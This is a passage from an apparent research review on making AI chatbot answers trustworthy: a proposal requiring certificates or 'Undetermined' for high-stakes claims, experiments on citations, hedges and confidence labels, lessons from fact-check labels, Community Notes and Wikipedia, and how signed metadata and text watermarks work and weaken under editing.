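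### The corruption case

Jülich works through a fictional case loosely based on the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s, in which oil companies bribed a member of the US cabinet. A journalist reports that a cabinet secretary leased federal oil reserves on very favourable terms, and there are rumours of loans and gifts from company executives. A citizen asks a chatbot whether the secretary behaved corruptly. The contract breaks "serious corruption" into parts, all of which need support:

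| Part of the claim | At first | After a congressional report |
|---|---|---|
| The secretary held the office | Established | Established |
| The secretary awarded the leases | Established | Established |
| The secretary received the payment | Incomplete records | Subpoenaed records |
| The lease terms were below market | No adequate valuation | Valuation from the new documents |
| The payment was worth at least $500,000 | $300,000 to $800,000 | $760,000 to $840,000 |
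| The payment was in exchange for the terms | No official finding | Committee finding |

At first the chatbot must return "Undetermined", because four parts lack evidence (U-EVIDENCE) and the valuation of the payment spans the threshold (U-MODEL). An answer such as "It is likely that the secretary was corrupt" would break the rule, because readers would still take it as a verdict. The chatbot lists what the record establishes and what is missing.

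The committee's report then supplies the missing grounds, and the entire new interval is above $500,000. Because every part is established and there is no certificate for the other side, the chatbot may assert the claim. The top of the interval rose from $800,000 to $840,000 because the new records led to a fresh valuation. Measuring the same evidence more precisely could not have raised it.

The citizen can accept all this evidence and still ask who chose the $500,000 threshold. If it were $800,000, the final interval would again include it, and the chatbot would have to return "Undetermined" even though the secretary's conduct would be the same. Jülich wants the threshold to be visible so that people can challenge it, and holds that the institutions that set it must defend it.

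Denying the claim of corruption would be much harder than asserting it. One corrupt exchange proves corruption, but evidence that this payment was small doesn't rule out another corrupt exchange. An innocent official could remain "Undetermined" for years, and readers might take that as a hint of guilt. Jülich proposes that contracts also include specific allegations, each naming a particular act and payment. Disproving one necessary part would then be enough to deny that allegation.

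### Why some questions must stay open

Jülich's design lemma concerns systems that guarantee a yes or no answer to every question within their scope. If such a system also backs every verdict with an adequate certificate, and every certificate for "no" refutes the claim, the system amounts to a decision procedure, which is a method that always finishes and returns a verdict with its proof.

The proof runs the system on an arbitrary question within the scope. The system finishes within its budget and returns yes or no. Because every verdict has a certificate, the record of the run must contain one. The record is finite and its certificates are checkable, so a program can check them one by one until it finds the right one and return it with the verdict. Therefore, if no such procedure exists within the contract's limits, a system that is required to give a verdict on every question within the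 scope must sometimes give one without a valid certificate.

Jülich sees four options for a developer, who can issue uncertified verdicts, treat a failure to prove the claim as a denial, exclude the hard cases from the scope, or allow "Undetermined". The lemma follows almost directly from its definitions, and Jülich values it for the design choices it exposes rather than for the proof. The lemma doesn't show how often questions lack a procedure. The question of Norhaven's notice period has one whenever the current code is available, since the system can look it up. The lemma also doesn't cover the corruption case, because Jülich doesn't assume that a committee's finding, which later evidence can overturn, proves the claim in the sense the lemma requires.

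### How well the proposal holds up

The paper reports no experiments, and no published critique of the proposal seems to exist yet. The proposal's most serious philosophical rival is reliabilism, the view held by many philosophers that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right. On that view, a citizen who knows that a chatbot is right about such matters 99% of the time has a good reason to believe it without a certificate.

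Jülich replies that a track record describes a class of answers and doesn't show the grounds for a particular one, so the citizen would have nothing specific to challenge. A journalist can answer for a mistake afterwards, but there may be nobody to answer for a chatbot's verdict. Reliability can still count as evidence. A conformal guarantee may form part of a certificate if the contract includes a sound rule for inferring the verdict from the guarantee.

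This reply is persuasive for an accusation against a named person, who needs to know the evidence to answer it. It is weaker for medicine, which the definition of high stakes also includes. A patient who asks at midnight whether two drugs interact would probably prefer a 99% reliable answer to "Undetermined".

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that because machines can't be held responsible, there are limits on when their outputs can serve as reasons for belief. Jülich takes them to require that someone accept responsibility for an output before it can justify anything. Jülich considers this a separate requirement, because an output can have a certificate without anyone being responsible for it, and a responsible person doesn't supply the grounds for believing it.

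Jülich concedes that verification may take substantial resources, especially when answers must be immediate. Developers could keep their existing models and put the certificate check between the model and the user, with the system returning "Undetermined" whenever it reached its resource limit. This would cap the resources used but leave more questions unanswered. Looking up a signed official document is easy, but the corruption verdict had to wait for a congressional inquiry, and most political controversies never get one. Prose evidence adds work because someone other than the model that extracted a finding has to confirm that it supports the claim. A chatbot under this rule might therefore answer "Undetermined" to most of the political questions that people care about.

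**Finding the claims.** The system has to identify a claim before it can check it. Jülich doesn't solve this problem for free text and suggests starting with templates or forms that fix the claim in advance. If the system can't match a sentence to a claim, it must return U-ADEQUACY for that sentence. But if a chatbot writes that the timing of the payments "will strike many people as remarkable", a program that looks for assertions of corruption may find none. Jülich accepts that the rule covers insinuation only if the system detects it, and that persuasion through tone or selection needs other remedies. The rule would therefore suit an official question-and-answer service better than an open-ended chatbot.

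Jülich leaves standards and thresholds to legal, democratic or professional bodies, so the proposal still has the arbiter that critics of truthfulness standards fear, though its choices are easier to see. If allies of one side controlled the congressional committee, its finding could still meet the contract's requirements. The chatbot would then repeat a corrupt verdict with a valid certificate. People could see that the verdict relied on the committee and challenge it, but Jülich admits that this requires the same public capacities whose decline motivates the proposal.

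The company that runs the chatbot could also leave out unfavourable evidence. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) relies on an earlier result that a log written only by the party under audit can't establish that nothing is missing. Jülich requires outside auditors, forbids selective disclosure and calls for a record of any required search for contrary evidence. Even a completed search doesn't prove that no such evidence exists, so the reliability of the verdict depends on the quality of the search.

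A company can lower its chatbot's abstention rate by narrowing the scope, without answering any more questions. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions and returns "Undetermined" to 400. If the company declares 300 of those out of scope, the rate falls from 40% to about 14% (100 out of 700), but the chatbot still answers the same 600 questions. Jülich wants systems to log exclusions separately, tell users when a question is out of scope, and submit changes in the contract to outside control. A simpler safeguard is to calculate coverage as the share of all questions answered, which is 60% before and after the change.

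A low rate of "Undetermined" isn't always good, but a high rate can do harm. Jülich gives the example of a benefits office that must decide a claim by a legal deadline when the system returns "Undetermined". The office still has to choose whether to pay, refuse or investigate further, so it needs a separate rule, such as a presumption in the claimant's favour. People with poor or missing records will probably get "Undetermined" more often, and may therefore face longer delays or closer scrutiny. Jülich wants institutions to track the rate for different groups and guarantee prompt access to a person who can decide.

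## What readers do with sources and stated uncertainty

The case for markers depends on readers using them well. Markers are meant to improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Researchers call accepting wrong answers overreliance and rejecting right ones underreliance.

### Why average trust is a poor measure

Many experiments ask people how much they trust an answer and report whether a marker moved the average. That average can't separate a helpful marker from a harmful one. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 housing questions right, and readers accept 90 of its answers. A developer tries a blanket notice and then a label on doubtful claims, and each cuts the number of accepted answers to 70:

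| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Readers' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | 72 | 18 | 90 | 26 |
| Blanket notice | 56 | 14 | 70 | 38 |
| Label on doubtful claims | 68 | 2 | 70 | 14 |

The last column adds the wrong answers that readers accepted to the right ones they rejected. Trust fell equally in both cases, but the notice added 12 mistakes and the label removed 12. (Rejecting a right answer does less harm if the reader then looks up the rule, so the notice may be less bad than its total suggests.)

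People's general trust in AI can also change without affecting what they believe. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes an experiment that measured the two separately. Participants read a misleading article written by an AI, some after reading an explanation of why AI content can mislead. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, reports that such interventions made people more sceptical of AI but did not reduce the influence of the specific misinformation.

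Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification directly. So when a marker changes reliance, it is often unclear whether people checked the answer or just felt differently about it.

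### Citations raise trust, even bad ones

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT, were cut to three sentences, and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations that were search results for the answer's text, while others saw random links taken from other people's questions. The citations appeared as numbers, and hovering over a number showed the web address.

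Readers rated answers with citations higher than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted random citations less than valid ones. Five citations raised ratings no more than one did. The effect was small, with the number of citations explaining about 0.7% of the variation in ratings (calculated from the reported F = 10.23, with 2 and 3,037 degrees of freedom). The test also seems to treat ten ratings from one person as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

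Participants who never hovered over a link saw the same thing whether the links were valid or random, so the lower rating for random links must come from the minority who did hover or from chance differences between the groups.

Ding and colleagues also found lower trust in answers whose citations people had checked. Participants chose what to check, so this doesn't establish that checking lowered trust. They probably checked the answers they already doubted, as the paper's theory predicts. Nobody graded the answers, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's trust was justified. Participants received a flat two dollars and lost nothing by trusting a wrong answer.

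Li and Aral found a similar effect in a large randomised experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). Links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were incorrect.

### Citations can also reduce reliance on wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, got a more encouraging result. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot. Each answer was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations, and the researchers recorded each person's own final answers.

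Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on both. When an explanation contradicted itself, though, people relied on wrong answers less than when there was no explanation at all. (An earlier study with 16 people thinking aloud had suggested that readers treat contradictions as a warning.)

Participants given either sources or an explanation felt more confident, rated the answer's justification higher and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, so questionnaires alone would not have shown the difference between the two. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

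Several differences in design could explain why random links looked harmful in one experiment and sources looked useful in another:

- **What the researchers measured.** Ding and colleagues recorded a feeling about an answer, while Kim and colleagues compared a decision with the truth. Sources could raise trust on average and still lead some readers to reject wrong answers.
- **What the links contained.** The sources for Theta came from real AI products and often had something to do with the question. A random link can't correct anyone.
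- **What participants had to do.** Theta's users had to settle on an answer to a hard question. The others only had to rate what they had read.

A tenant who reads that the notice period is 30 days and opens the cited section 14 will see that it is actually 60. If the link leads instead to section 41, on stairwell lighting, the tenant learns that the citation is wrong but still doesn't know the notice period. Both citations look equally credible to a tenant who doesn't open them.

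The Theta experiment fits this account. According to the summary in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), participants who verified the sources got better at judging when to rely on the answer, though some overreliance remained. The benefit of a citation therefore depends heavily on whether people open it.

### Few readers open the sources

In the experiment with random links, participants checked at least one citation in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any, even though hovering over a citation number counted as a check. These checks were spread across 83 of the 197 people who saw citations.

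Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, but gave them no instructions about the references. Even though they had been asked to judge accuracy, the students mostly did not hover over or click the references. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every system and were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students at one university can't establish a general rate, and someone can read a visible link without moving the mouse.

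People's own reports of how often they check answers are more favorable. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, of whom 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said never and 1.4% said always. This is compatible with the low rates above, since someone who checks one answer in ten verifies some of the time.

Almost all of these participants were doing tasks set by researchers. ProMarket published an account of a field experiment in which people used Google for their own purposes. In early 2026, more than 1,000 users installed a browser extension that, for two weeks, either left Google's AI Overviews in place or removed them. When an overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%. These figures don't measure how often people checked an overview's own citations, and a person who gets a correct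 answer may have no reason to click. They do suggest that people visit the original pages less when a convenient answer is available, even when the questions are their own.

### What prompts people to check

A low rate of checking would matter less if readers checked the answers that needed it. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,417 Germans on which answers people choose to verify. It used a conjoint design, in which researchers randomly vary several features at once to see which ones influence people's choices. Here they varied AI answers to political questions about the 2024 European elections by whether they carried a reminder to verify, what sources they cited, how true they were and what topic they covered.

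Neither reminders nor cited sources made participants significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. The content mattered more, and people who already doubted an answer were more likely to want to check it. Highly credible sources made participants less likely to check, regardless of how much they trusted those sources. Checking less is reasonable if the source supports the claim, but the audits of research agents found that cited pages often don't. A well-known source cited for a false claim may discourage readers from making the check that would expose the error. The experiment recorded what people said they would verify, and no election decision depended on it.

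Much of the variation in how often people check a chatbot's answers comes from the readers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked the chatbot's answer every time and others never did. Their existing trust in chatbots predicted checking better than the properties of the answer did.

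Participants still relied on the chatbot too much in some cases and too little in others, although they could easily use a search engine. Half of them had a warm, friendly chatbot, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with a neutral one. Consulting another AI predicted higher accuracy, while ordinary web search did not. Participants chose their own sources, so this doesn't prove that a second chatbot is a better check than web search. They earned £0.10 per question answered, which gave them little reason to spend five minutes verifying an answer.

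### Passages help more than explanations

Some systems show readers the evidence without requiring a click. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this on 162 Americans, 54 in each group. Participants judged facts that an AI had extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had replaced 30% of the facts with plausible false ones. One group got the full article, another got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third got an AI-written explanation.

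The researchers report acceptance and accuracy for each group, and these are enough to work out how people treated right and wrong answers separately. If r is the share of right answers accepted and w the share of wrong ones accepted, then

acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

Solving for r and w gives the fourth and fifth rows of the table:

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
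|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (r) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (w) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The group given the AI explanation accepted more than half of the false facts. On wrong answers, its accuracy was far below that of the full-article group (d = 1.18) and the passage group (d = 1.78). The measure d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and speed might still choose the AI explanation.

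Irons and colleagues treat an acceptance rate of 70% as the benchmark for appropriate reliance, because 70% of the answers were right. This benchmark is too lenient, since someone who accepted 70% of the answers at random would meet it. The full-article group came within two points of it while accepting about a quarter of the false facts.

The test may have been unfair to AI explanations. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected anyway. An honest checker would probably mislead people less often. The set-up is still a useful test of formal compliance without substance, because a fluent justification of a false claim persuaded most readers who saw it.

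When an answer summarised several parts of an article, readers with the full text did best, although their lead over readers given passages was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Irons and colleagues excluded articles on which people had not opened the evidence, so these figures describe only readers who opened it. The participants were members of the public who received flat pay and had no use for a database about animals.

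For the tenant, the results favour printing the relevant sentence of section 14 beside the claim, with a link to the whole section. People also seem to want this. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, participants preferred source excerpts to bare links because excerpts took less effort to check.

### Hedges in the first person

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges change what people do. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right half the time. For one of these three groups, half the answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...", and the third saw no hedges.

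First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and raised the accuracy of their final answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that the gain came from less overreliance on wrong answers, though some overreliance remained. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. This isn't strong evidence that the pronoun matters, because impersonal hedges may have had an effect too small to detect in this sample.

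The hedges were placed at random on right and wrong answers, so they didn't indicate which answers to doubt. They could still raise accuracy because the AI was so unreliable. Suppose people who drop the AI's answer do their own research and get 70% right. If the AI is right half of the time, switching raises their accuracy by 20 percentage points. If the AI were right 95% of the time, switching would lower it by 25 points. Consistent with this, Yazan and colleagues note that people with AI in this experiment did worse overall than people without it.

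When half of the answers in an experiment are wrong, any cue that makes readers more cautious looks good. A developer with a more accurate chatbot needs hedges that match the chatbot's actual errors, and would have to test them at its real error rate.

### Confidence labels and percentages

Li and Aral also tested highlighting that showed an AI search engine's confidence in its statements. The highlighting lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low, perhaps because any highlight reminds readers that the answer could be wrong. This result gives companies that fear losing users another reason not to display confidence.

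Warren and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 5,151 American AI users. Each person studied a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a physics problem, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. The answer was either right or wrong, and it had either no indicator or one of five: a short confidence label, the same label in a prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a verbal statement of confidence.

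The type of indicator explained between 0.2% and 0.4% of the variation in ratings. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, the level it stated did have an effect, which the table compares with the effect of being right. The scores are average ratings of accuracy, from 1 to 5:

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence stated | 3.77 |
| Low confidence stated | 3.62 |
| Answer was right | 3.77 |
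| Answer was wrong | 3.62 |

The researchers assigned high and low confidence labels without regard to correctness. The labels affected readers' ratings about as much as the answers' correctness did, and neither had much effect. Readers also rated medical answers lower than others, but there was no sign that this extra scepticism helped them tell the correct maximum dose of 2,400 mg a day from the incorrect one of 7,400 mg.

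The effects of the indicators disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. This counts little against the indicators, because readers who already know whether an answer is correct don't need them. A more serious limitation is that no participant had a real plant, exam or prescription that depended on the answer. Participants also couldn't open the sources, so the experiment tested their first impressions of the display, not how people use it.

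Readers trusted percentages slightly less than short labels (d = 0.13), although most of the eight interviewees had preferred percentages. The interviewees disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took 85% as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. A tenant who reads "Confidence: 90%" that way has no reason to call the housing office, so even a calibrated number needs a plain explanation, such as "about nine in ten answers with this label are right".

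### What readers infer from an explanation

Even without a label, readers form an impression of how sure the model is. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. People who read the model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

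The gap narrowed when the explanations reflected the model's internal confidence. Blanchard and colleagues count this among the more promising interventions. They also include descriptions of where a system tends to fail, which helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately in three kinds of task. General warnings did worse. Medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes were no less likely to take its diagnostic advice than students who saw no notice. For the Norhaven chatbot, "This system often misses amendments from the past month" would probably do more than New York's proposed notice, because the tenant would know what to check.

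## Evidence from content moderation and provenance labels

Most experiments with AI answers used tasks set by researchers, whereas real platforms have attached markers to content for longer and at a much larger scale. Facebook began putting fact-checkers' warnings on news stories after the 2016 US election, Wikipedia's editors have demanded sources for about twenty years, and AI companies now mark much of what their systems produce. Gahntz (2023), in *AI’s Content Moderation Moment is Here*, argued that rules for AI output can draw on this experience, though content moderation still works badly.

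These markers differ in who adds them and when:

| Marker | Who adds it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker's warning | A platform, after an outside fact-checker has read the post | Usually after publication |
| Community Note on X | Volunteers, if enough other volunteers approve | Hours or days after publication |
| Wikipedia citation | The editor who adds the claim, or a later one | With the claim or afterwards |
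| Watermark or signed metadata | The AI company's software | As the system produces the content |
| Source, scope or confidence in an AI answer | The model that wrote the answer | Before anyone reads it |

A moderation label usually comes from a third party, often after many people have seen the post. A model's label on its own text has the advantage of being there before anyone reads it, but no independent party has checked the claim.

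### Warning labels reduce belief and sharing

According to MIT Sloan, most major platforms have worked with outside fact-checkers and attached warnings to content they found false or misleading. Meta ended its US programme in 2025 and switched to notes by users. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) reviews the research and concludes that such labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. The size of the effect depends on how a platform implements the label and on what the post contains.

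In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), Martel and Rand then pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 people saw true and false news posts, either without labels or with warnings on a high proportion of the false ones. They found that the warnings reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. Among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

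The researchers suggested two reasons why a warning would work on someone who distrusts fact-checkers, according to the British Psychological Society. People may believe a particular label while doubting fact-checkers in general, or they may worry about their reputation if they share something with a warning on it. Reputation matters less for a private chatbot answer, so the effect on sharing is a poor guide to what the Norhaven tenant would do.

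Readers may well accept warnings from an AI. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared warnings attributed to the platform, other users, fact-checkers and an AI. All four lowered trust in false information, the AI's slightly more than the others. Earlier studies of who gives the warning had mixed results. In this experiment, though, the AI was judging someone else's post, and readers might respond differently to an AI's warnings about its own writing.

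The benefit of warnings carries over to AI text only if the model puts them on false claims. In the experiments, researchers put warnings on posts they knew to be false, so any drop in belief was an improvement. Suppose a chatbot puts warnings on 20 claims, of which 8 are false and 12 are true, and each warning makes a quarter of readers stop believing the claim. For every 100 readers, the warnings remove 200 false beliefs and 300 true ones.

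### The implied truth effect

Fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people post, so most false posts carry no warning. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed that a missing warning can make a false headline more believable, because some readers assume a fact-checker has approved it.

This can be a rational inference. Suppose a reader gives a headline a probability p of being true and thinks there is a probability c that fact-checkers have examined it. Assume for simplicity that fact-checkers never make mistakes. A true headline then never gets a warning, and a false one escapes with probability 1 − c. When the reader sees no warning, the probability that the headline is true becomes

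p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If a reader thinks a headline is 50% likely to be true, and fact-checkers label 75% of false headlines, the reader should be 80% sure of the headline when it has no label. If fact-checkers label only 10% of false headlines, the figure is 53%. Pennycook and colleagues use a more general model, which allows for mistakes by fact-checkers, and also find that a missing label should raise the reader's estimate. One possible remedy in the model is to label true headlines too. A headline without a label is then one that nobody has checked, and the reader's estimate stays at 50%.

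In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of the false headlines that carried them by 0.032 and raised that of the other headlines by 0.011. Both effects are small, but when asked about the headlines without warnings, 21.5% of the participants who answered thought that someone had checked and verified them.

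The second experiment used a much more visible red stamp with the word "FALSE" and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. The researchers told them that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. When there were no stamps, participants said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When most of the false headlines had a stamp, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones. Adding a "TRUE" stamp to most of the true headlines eliminated the implied truth effect and slightly reversed it.

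With three-quarters of the false headlines stamped, the policy still helped, since participants would share about 21% of all false headlines instead of 29.8%. It would do harm if stamps reached few enough of them. If the two rates stayed at 16.1% and 36.2%, the break-even point would be

16.1s + 36.2(1 − s) = 29.8

which gives s = 32%, where s is the share of false headlines with a stamp. The real break-even point is probably lower, because people who rarely see a warning have less reason to think that someone checked everything else.

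The implied truth effect probably carries over to AI answers, especially if a chatbot displays only its low confidence levels. The tenant who sees "60%" beside the ten-day limit may assume everything else has been verified. Unlike fact-checkers, software can assess every claim. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are right, and the software marks 6 of the 10 wrong claims and 5 of the 90 right ones. Of the 89 unmarked claims, 85 are right. That is about 96%, up from 90%, so readers should trust unmarked claims more, but not completely. Publishing the 96% figure would work like the "TRUE" stamp, because it would tell readers what a missing marker means.

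### Community Notes on X

On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears under the post only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past find it helpful. This requirement is meant to stop one political side from voting its own notes through.

*References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) found that the odds of raters finding a note on X helpful were 2.7 times as high when it linked to an outside source. Links to strongly partisan sources did worse. The study compared existing notes, and volunteers who add links may write better notes in other ways, so the link itself probably explains only part of the difference. In 2023, X began requiring a source in every proposed note.

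The effect of a source on raters doesn't carry over well to a model's citations. A volunteer who cites a partisan site has to persuade people from the other side, but ChatGPT didn't have to do that when it cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. Most readers also never open the link.

Notes also slow the spread of a post, but most arrive late. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts and estimated how each would have spread without a note. Notes reduced reposts by about 46% after they were attached, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post. Dividing 12 by 46 suggests that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

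This is the best evidence for adding markers before publication. A marker present from the first view could prevent as many reposts as a note even if it were only about a quarter as effective. But the comparison assumes the marker is as accurate as the note, and notes are accurate partly because they appear only after being rated.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of the roughly 1.7 million notes it examined had never been published. Many presumably should not have been, because they were wrong, repeated another note or argued that the post needed none. But accurate notes can also go unpublished. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes, and found that 74% of the posts had no note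 visible to all users.

The low publication rate resembles abstention under a strict threshold. Disputed political claims are affected most because raters from opposing sides disagree about them. A model that writes its own markers can mark every claim without anyone's agreement, even where agreement would have been informative. In July 2025 X began a pilot that combines the two approaches by letting AI systems propose notes and human raters decide which ones appear.

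### Wikipedia: sources that other people check

Wikipedia's verifiability policy is the closest large-scale precedent for a sourcing requirement. Editors must give an inline citation for quotations and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. The source must be reliable and directly support the claim, but editors don't have to prove that the claim is true. Anyone may remove a claim that lacks a required citation, and anyone who restores it must supply one.

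Wikipedia's citation rule has worked fairly well, though slowly and incompletely. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the share of sentences missing a needed citation had fallen by 20 percentage points in a decade. It also found that more than half of the sentences that needed a citation had one, and that fewer than 1% of references cited sources the community regards as unreliable. The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 11% of the reference links on Wikipedia no longer worked and that 54% of articles had at least one dead link.

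Ordinary Wikipedia readers rarely check sources. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, found about one click on a reference for every 300 page views. The system can still work because everyone reads the same page. If an article gets 300,000 views, readers click on its references about 1,000 times, and any one of them who notices that a source doesn't support the text can fix it for all later readers. Editors who watch the page also check it.

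An AI answer usually has one reader. If that reader is a tenant with a one-in-300 chance of opening section 41, the false citation will almost certainly survive, and if the tenant does find the mistake, nobody else benefits. So the success of Wikipedia's rule doesn't carry over to private answers, even if a model follows the same rule. A company could recover some of the benefit by storing citations that people have checked and reusing them when someone else asks the same question. That would work well for common questions, such as the notice period thousands of tenants ask about, but badly for unusual ones.

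Wiki Education, a nonprofit that supports students who write for Wikipedia, ran new articles from its courses through an AI detector. It reported in January 2026 that only about 7% of the flagged articles cited invented sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification because the real, relevant sources they cited did not contain the information attributed to them. Staff had to read the sources to discover this, and some articles took longer to repair than to write.

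### How signed metadata and watermarks work

Provenance labels record where content came from and don't address whether it is true. Two techniques dominate.

Signed metadata is a record stored alongside the content in a file. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When software creates an image, it records what made the image, computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the image changes), and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the signer's public certificate to check who signed the record and whether the image still matches it. A valid signature doesn't prove that the record is true, since a dishonest company can sign a false one.

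Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the things that can remove the metadata. Copying a paragraph from a chatbot into an email also loses it, because only the characters carry over, not the file containing it.

A text watermark is hidden in the choice of words. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), it replaces the ordinary random draw for each token with one that depends on a secret key and the last few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can test whether they fit the pattern. Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Google DeepMind compared user ratings of watermarked and ordinary answers and found no significant difference.

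A simplified watermark shows why detection needs a long passage. Suppose the key assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible token at each position, as if by tossing a coin. Ordinary text then contains about 50% ones, and suppose that watermarked text contains 60%. The detector flags a passage only if chance would produce so many ones less than 1% of the time:

| Length of passage | Ones needed | Watermarked passages detected |
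|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 34 (68%) | about 16% |
| 200 tokens | 117 (58.5%) | about 69% |
| 400 tokens | 224 (56%) | about 95% |

OpenAI's results for its own watermark, textGrain, are similar. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on psychology, at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the writer has less choice of words. The tenant's full answer, including its source, scope and confidence, is about 44 tokens long, much shorter than the 200-token passages.

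Factual text also gives the software few word choices for embedding a watermark. In "Your landlord must give you 60 days' notice", it can't swap "60" for another number without making the sentence false. Anthropic makes the same point about Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can follow "Principia", and about most computer code. The watermark is therefore weakest in short factual statements, which are the ones a tenant most needs to check.

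Editing weakens a watermark more than one might expect, because each word choice depends on the words before it. If the pattern at one position depends on that word and the four before it, all five must survive. When an editor changes 10% of the words at random, all five survive 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. When the editor changes 25%, they survive only 24% of the time. According to OpenAI figures reported by the South Korean outlet iNews24 (정, 2026, *AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입*), detection of 400-token texts fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

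Attackers can also forge a watermark by imitating its pattern in other text, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* warns. The paper proposes also showing readers exact matches for a passage elsewhere on the web, which wouldn't need the cooperation of whoever wrote the text.

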